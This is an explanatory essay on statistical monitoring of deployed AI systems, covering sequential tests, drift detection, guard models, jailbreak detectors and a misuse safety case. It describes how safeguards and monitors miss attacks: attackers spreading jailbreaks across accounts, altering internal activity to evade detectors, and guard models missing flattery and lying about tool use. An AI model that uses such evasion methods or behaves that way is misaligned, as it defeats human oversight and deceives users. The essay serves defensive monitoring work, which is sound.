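Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 harmful requests, and its owner wants to know if the rate rises to three in 1,000. If the owner runs an ordinary statistical test every week, and each test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one language model marks another's answers and the marker may change. The usual rolling test raised alarms on 67% to 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

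A running likelihood ratio avoids this. It starts at 1, and after each request the owner multiplies it by the probability of the result at the higher failure rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.003/0.001, or 3, and a safe answer multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. The owner raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000.

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the rate has risen. While the normal rate holds, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

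0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1.

A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and stops on reaching £1,000 ends with no more than £1 on average, so the chance of reaching £1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The chance of a false alarm is therefore also at most one in 1,000, however long the owner keeps watching. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

If the rate has in fact risen, the logarithm of the ratio grows with each request by an average of

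0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013.

The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the alarm takes about 6.9/0.0013, or 5,300 requests. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no test with the same limit on false alarms can need fewer requests on average. The ratio takes slightly longer than this, because it triples at each failure and usually overshoots the threshold. By the time the alarm sounds, the chatbot has given about 16 harmful answers, when about five would have been normal. If it receives 2,000 harmful requests a month, its owner waits almost three months for the alarm.

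The owner also has to guess the new rate. If the true rate rises only to two in 1,000, the same monitor needs about 35,000 requests to raise an alarm. A long good record also delays the alarm, because every safe answer lowers the ratio. After 10,000 requests at the normal rate, the ratio has typically fallen to about 1/8,000, and an alarm then takes about 12,300 requests instead of 5,300.

Engineers deal with the second problem by restarting the monitor. One method, CUSUM, keeps the ratio from falling below 1. Another, Shiryaev–Roberts, starts a new bet at every observation and adds up the winnings. Both methods weaken the guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of c, the guarantee is only that the first false alarm takes at least c observations on average. An owner who wants that average to be at least a million needs a threshold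 of a million, and the monitor then takes roughly 10,600 requests to detect the rise to three in 1,000.

### Changes that nobody predicted

A conformal test martingale can detect a change without a guess about failure rates. "Martingale" means the gambler's money in a fair game, and "conformal" refers to the monitor's comparison of new observations with old ones. The monitor scores each observation for strangeness, for example by the size of a prediction error, and calculates p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The simplest way to bet that strange observations are becoming more common is to multiply the money by 1.5 − p after each observation. A very strange observation with p = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 gives 0.6. The average factor is 1 while nothing changes,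 so Ville's limit on false alarms applies again.

In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster, Han and colleagues tested monitors of this kind on programs that predicted medical spending, bicycle hire and a property of superconductors. After a harmful change, their monitor raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations. A method that tracks prediction failures directly, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), took 537 to 803 observations with the same 1% limit on false alarms. When both methods restarted regularly, the gap was much smaller, and on the bicycle data it disappeared.

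A monitor must avoid false alarms as well as react quickly, because many changes do no harm. If a hospital's program for predicting sepsis starts to receive more young patients, whose risk is low and easy to predict, a plain monitor may raise an alarm even though the predictions are still as good. WATCH gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new patients, and raises an alarm only if the results still look unusual. A second monitor tracks only the patients' characteristics. If both monitors raise an alarm, the patients have probably changed too much for the program. If only the main monitor does, the patients have probably stayed the same while the disease has changed, for example because a new microbe is spreading.

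A monitor can measure prediction error only if it receives the right answer soon after the prediction. A hospital that predicts sepsis finds out whether the patient had it, but a pharmacy seldom finds out whether its chatbot gave sound advice.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for text that learns what to watch for as data arrives. Before each observation, it can use all earlier observations to choose its next bet. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. In the paper's tests, thirty observations from before the change were enough to keep false alarms under control.

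The method was tested on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted in a hospital's rheumatology department, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known update. Monitors that learned what to watch for detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. The questions also helped to explain the change by showing that doctors less often needed to restructure the notes or cut irrelevant material after the update. Many of the department's doctors thought the new notes were better, but the alarm was still useful because any evidence about the old version's safety needed checking.

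A customer can also check for silent updates by regularly sending a model the same prompts. With hundreds of prompts, the test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) could detect changes in how toxic a model's answers were or how well it translated. The customer can set how large a change to tolerate. Some tolerance is necessary because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that two models gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of questions when researchers asked again. The same paper describes a much larger change in ChatGPT-5, which Kirgis and colleagues tested twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

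### A monitor with its own lapsed assurance

Ville's limit holds only if the order of the observations does not matter when nothing has really changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, checked this in a system that corrects forecasts of electricity use, road traffic and weather while it runs. On artificial data that met the condition, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one run out of 60. On real data, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed them in only about seven.

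Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in the data. But the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, so its own adjustments were enough to break the condition. In the real forecasts, neighbouring observations also shared 95 of their 96 values. Messages to a chatbot depend on one another too, though less mechanically. Ten messages may come from one conversation, and a news story may prompt a thousand customers to ask the same thing. Before relying on the theory, an owner should therefore run the monitor over a period known to be normal and count the alarms.

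### Classifiers that age

Malware detection has faced these problems for longer than most fields. Developers keep changing their malware, so a classifier trained on last year's programs gradually stops recognising this year's. Transcend (Jordaney et al., 2017) is a method for detecting this before the classifier's accuracy falls. It compares each new program with the training examples of the class the classifier has chosen. If nearly all of them fit that class better than the new program does, Transcend treats the decision as unreliable. Conformal monitors make the same comparison.

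Two years later, Pendlebury and colleagues showed in TESSERACT that many malware classifiers had never been as good as their published scores, some of which were close to perfect. Researchers had often trained a classifier on programs newer than the ones they tested it on, which is impossible in real use. They had also tested on unrealistically large shares of malware. Using 129,000 Android apps from three years, TESSERACT trained classifiers on older apps, tested them on newer ones, and measured how performance fell month by month. A buyer can use monthly results like these to estimate how long a test result will stay useful, if malware keeps changing at a similar pace.

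Later work has concentrated on keeping classifiers up to date. Transcendent, a 2022 successor, reduced the computation needed for the comparison. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) had analysts label the apps whose classifications were least certain, and retrained their classifier regularly. With this method, it missed 9% of malware over several years of data, compared with 14% for the best earlier method. The classifier still became less accurate over time, but retraining outpaced the decline.

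### Unfamiliar inputs to language models

AI developers use guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a conversation is safe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models detect failures unlike any in their training data in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that new ones are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own and left seven kinds out of the training data. These included jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about tool use.

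With false alarms limited to 1% of ordinary safe conversations, one guard model caught 91% of failures of a familiar kind and an average of 39% of failures of unfamiliar kinds. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar material raised that average to 46%. One detector measures how surprising the text is to a model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46% to 70%, but the combination caught only about 2% of conversations with hidden tool use and under 1% of those with insecure code. In another comparison, a small guard model with a detector did at least as well as a model 20 times its size without one.

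The detectors also reacted to unfamiliar but harmless conversations. With both detectors, the monitor flagged 98% of safe conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone had flagged none of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the training data of the detector based on internal activity reduced its rate from 98% to about 8%. The original alarms were wrong about the individual conversations, but they were good evidence that the assurance did not cover Swahili, since nobody had tested the system in that language. If the pharmacy's customers start to write in Portuguese, its managers need to see the sudden rise in unfamiliar messages.

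Better engineering may not stop detectors from missing unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only the distinctions its task requires. They trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed the features that separate cats from dogs, so a detector based on its internal activity scored an AUROC of only 0.54 at telling dogs from the familiar pictures, where 0.5 is guessing. Choosing the most informative features helped, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar picture made other kinds harder to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, also shows them doing much worse on unfamiliar pictures that resemble the familiar ones. A jailbreak phrased as an ordinary customer's question may be hard to detect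 for the same reason.

The choice of "normal" examples used to set a detector's alarm threshold also matters. Researchers often use curated prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. When they set the thresholds with curated prompts and a target of 5% false alarms, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. After they reset the thresholds with real users' prompts and a 1% target, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although some had AUROC scores above 0.9.

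Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 42% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. In 100,000 messages, it flags 42 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so only 4% of its alarms are real. Staff who have to read that many false alarms will probably start to skim.

Training a detector on a new attack can also make it worse at detecting others. On one model, adding examples of one attack family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% and slightly lowered detection of the others. On another model, it cut average detection of the other 11 families from 47% to about 10% and did not improve detection of the added one. An owner who updates a detector therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

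### From attackers' effort to an estimate of risk

A filter's owner can also measure how much effort it takes to get past the filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use that measurement to estimate risk and keep the estimate up to date. The example concerns novices, defined as people with little expertise and less than $30,000, who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

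1. Experts write a list of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each has fulfilled after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would slow the exercise down, so a separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the scores.
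3. The developer combines the results into a function E(r), the extra time a novice would need to get r requests past the safeguards.
4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. The developer then moves each point on that curve later by the extra time.
5. Experts also estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how much damage a success would do. The developer multiplies these together, subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and compares the result with a limit.

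If a novice makes Q requests a day, the fourth step is

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q),

where p_open and p_safe are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given time. For example, suppose 1,000 requests at ten a day would give a novice a 10% chance of success after 100 days. If the red team's results imply 150 extra days, the novice has to work for 250 days to get the same chance. Suppose one novice in ten would persist for 100 days, but only one in 100 for 250. The safeguards then cut the number who get that far by nine-tenths.

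The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. The red team still looks for weaknesses and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks that others have found. If someone posts a jailbreak that cuts the extra 150 days to ten, the developer can enter the new figure into the model that day and see that most of the protection is gone.

In the example, the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk heading for the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs time to use the answers, so a one-month response was fast enough. A one-month response would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days and a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave such harms to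 future work.

They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such crimes or how long they persist. If the experts' estimate of attempts is ten times too low, so is the estimated risk. The method is more reliable for measuring change, because an error that is constant from month to month does not hide a sudden fall in E(r). The calculation also assumes that the red team is at least as capable as the novices and that the model behaves the same in testing as in use.

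### Bounties and the price of a jailbreak

The developer in the example also pays a bounty to anyone who reports a jailbreak, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. A falling price can therefore be a warning that the safeguards have become easier to defeat. But the price may also fall because fewer people want to buy, and the best jailbreaks may never be for sale. FAR.AI's cost estimates, from $58 for one leading model to more than $14,200 for another, compare models at a single point in time. To use such estimates as a warning, a developer would have to repeat a search of the same quality every few months, adding new techniques, and check whether the cost falls.

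An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or skilled people may have found better-paid work, possibly with criminals. The developer can reduce this doubt by recording how many people tried and for how long. An unclaimed bounty is evidence of strong safeguards if skilled people spent two thousand hours trying to win it, but not if nobody tried.

### Thresholds tied to claims

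*UL 4600* calls the measurements it attaches to claims safety performance indicators, and not every figure a company collects qualifies as one. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. That figure becomes an indicator only when it has a threshold that accounts for the vehicle's other sensors, because whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on them.

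Indicators can be lagging, like collisions, or leading, like a rise in emergency stops without a collision. Some violations can be seen only across a whole fleet of vehicles. If a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that rate, and only the combined record of all the vehicles can show whether there are too many.

The pharmacy could use indicators like these:

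| What the assurance assumes | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the testers tried | Answers to 300 fixed prompts, compared every week | A sequential test raises an alarm | Ask the supplier, and repeat the safety tests |
| Customers write in English | Share of messages in other languages | 1% | Test in the new language |
| Jailbreaks are hard to find | Time a hired tester needs to find one | Under 20 hours | Strengthen the filter, and test it again |
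| The model has not seen the test requests | Failures on the old list and on a fresh, secret one | Clearly more on the fresh list | Retire the old list |

The managers would have to choose the numbers themselves, and to revise them if they proved too strict or too lax.

Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses to a violation, from driving more slowly to withdrawing the whole fleet. They also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious incident occurs and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is missing a measurement, and engineers should look for it as well as for the cause of the incident.

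### Quiet attackers, rare disasters and ignored alarms

An attacker can hide in normal traffic. If 20 of a service's million daily messages come from someone with a working jailbreak, and all 20 succeed, the daily failure rate rises by only 0.002 percentage points. The attacker can also spread the messages over many accounts. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. They cite other work in which attackers who knew about such a detector altered the model's internal activity to evade it. Watching traffic is therefore a poor substitute for paying people to attack the system, although it may reveal a jailbreak once many customers have copied it.

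Counting rare disasters reveals a rise in their rate too late. In the earlier example, the alarm came after about 16 failures, and that number hardly depends on how rare the failures are. If the rate rises from one to three in a million, detection takes about 5.3 million observations, but still about 16 failures. Since nobody can wait for 16 disasters, the owner has to count something more common that tends to precede them, such as harmful drafts that the filter caught at the last moment. This works only if these events really are connected to disasters and people take them seriously. NASA recorded O-ring damage for years before the Challenger disaster, but concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it.

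Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. NASA had a formal launch constraint, but the manager who could enforce it could also waive it. Automating the response removes the temptation to waive it but creates another risk. In Han and Qu's forecasting system, each alarm automatically changed how the program learned. Repeated alarms amplified the effect of one brief disturbance in the weather data, and at its peak the error was 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

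The response can depend on how disruptive a false alarm would be. If the pharmacy's monitor reports a jailbreak that uses photographs, a program can turn off photo uploads at once, because a mistaken alarm would cause a few hours of inconvenience. Withdrawing the chatbot requires a person who can do it the same day without needing permission from the people whose sales depend on it.
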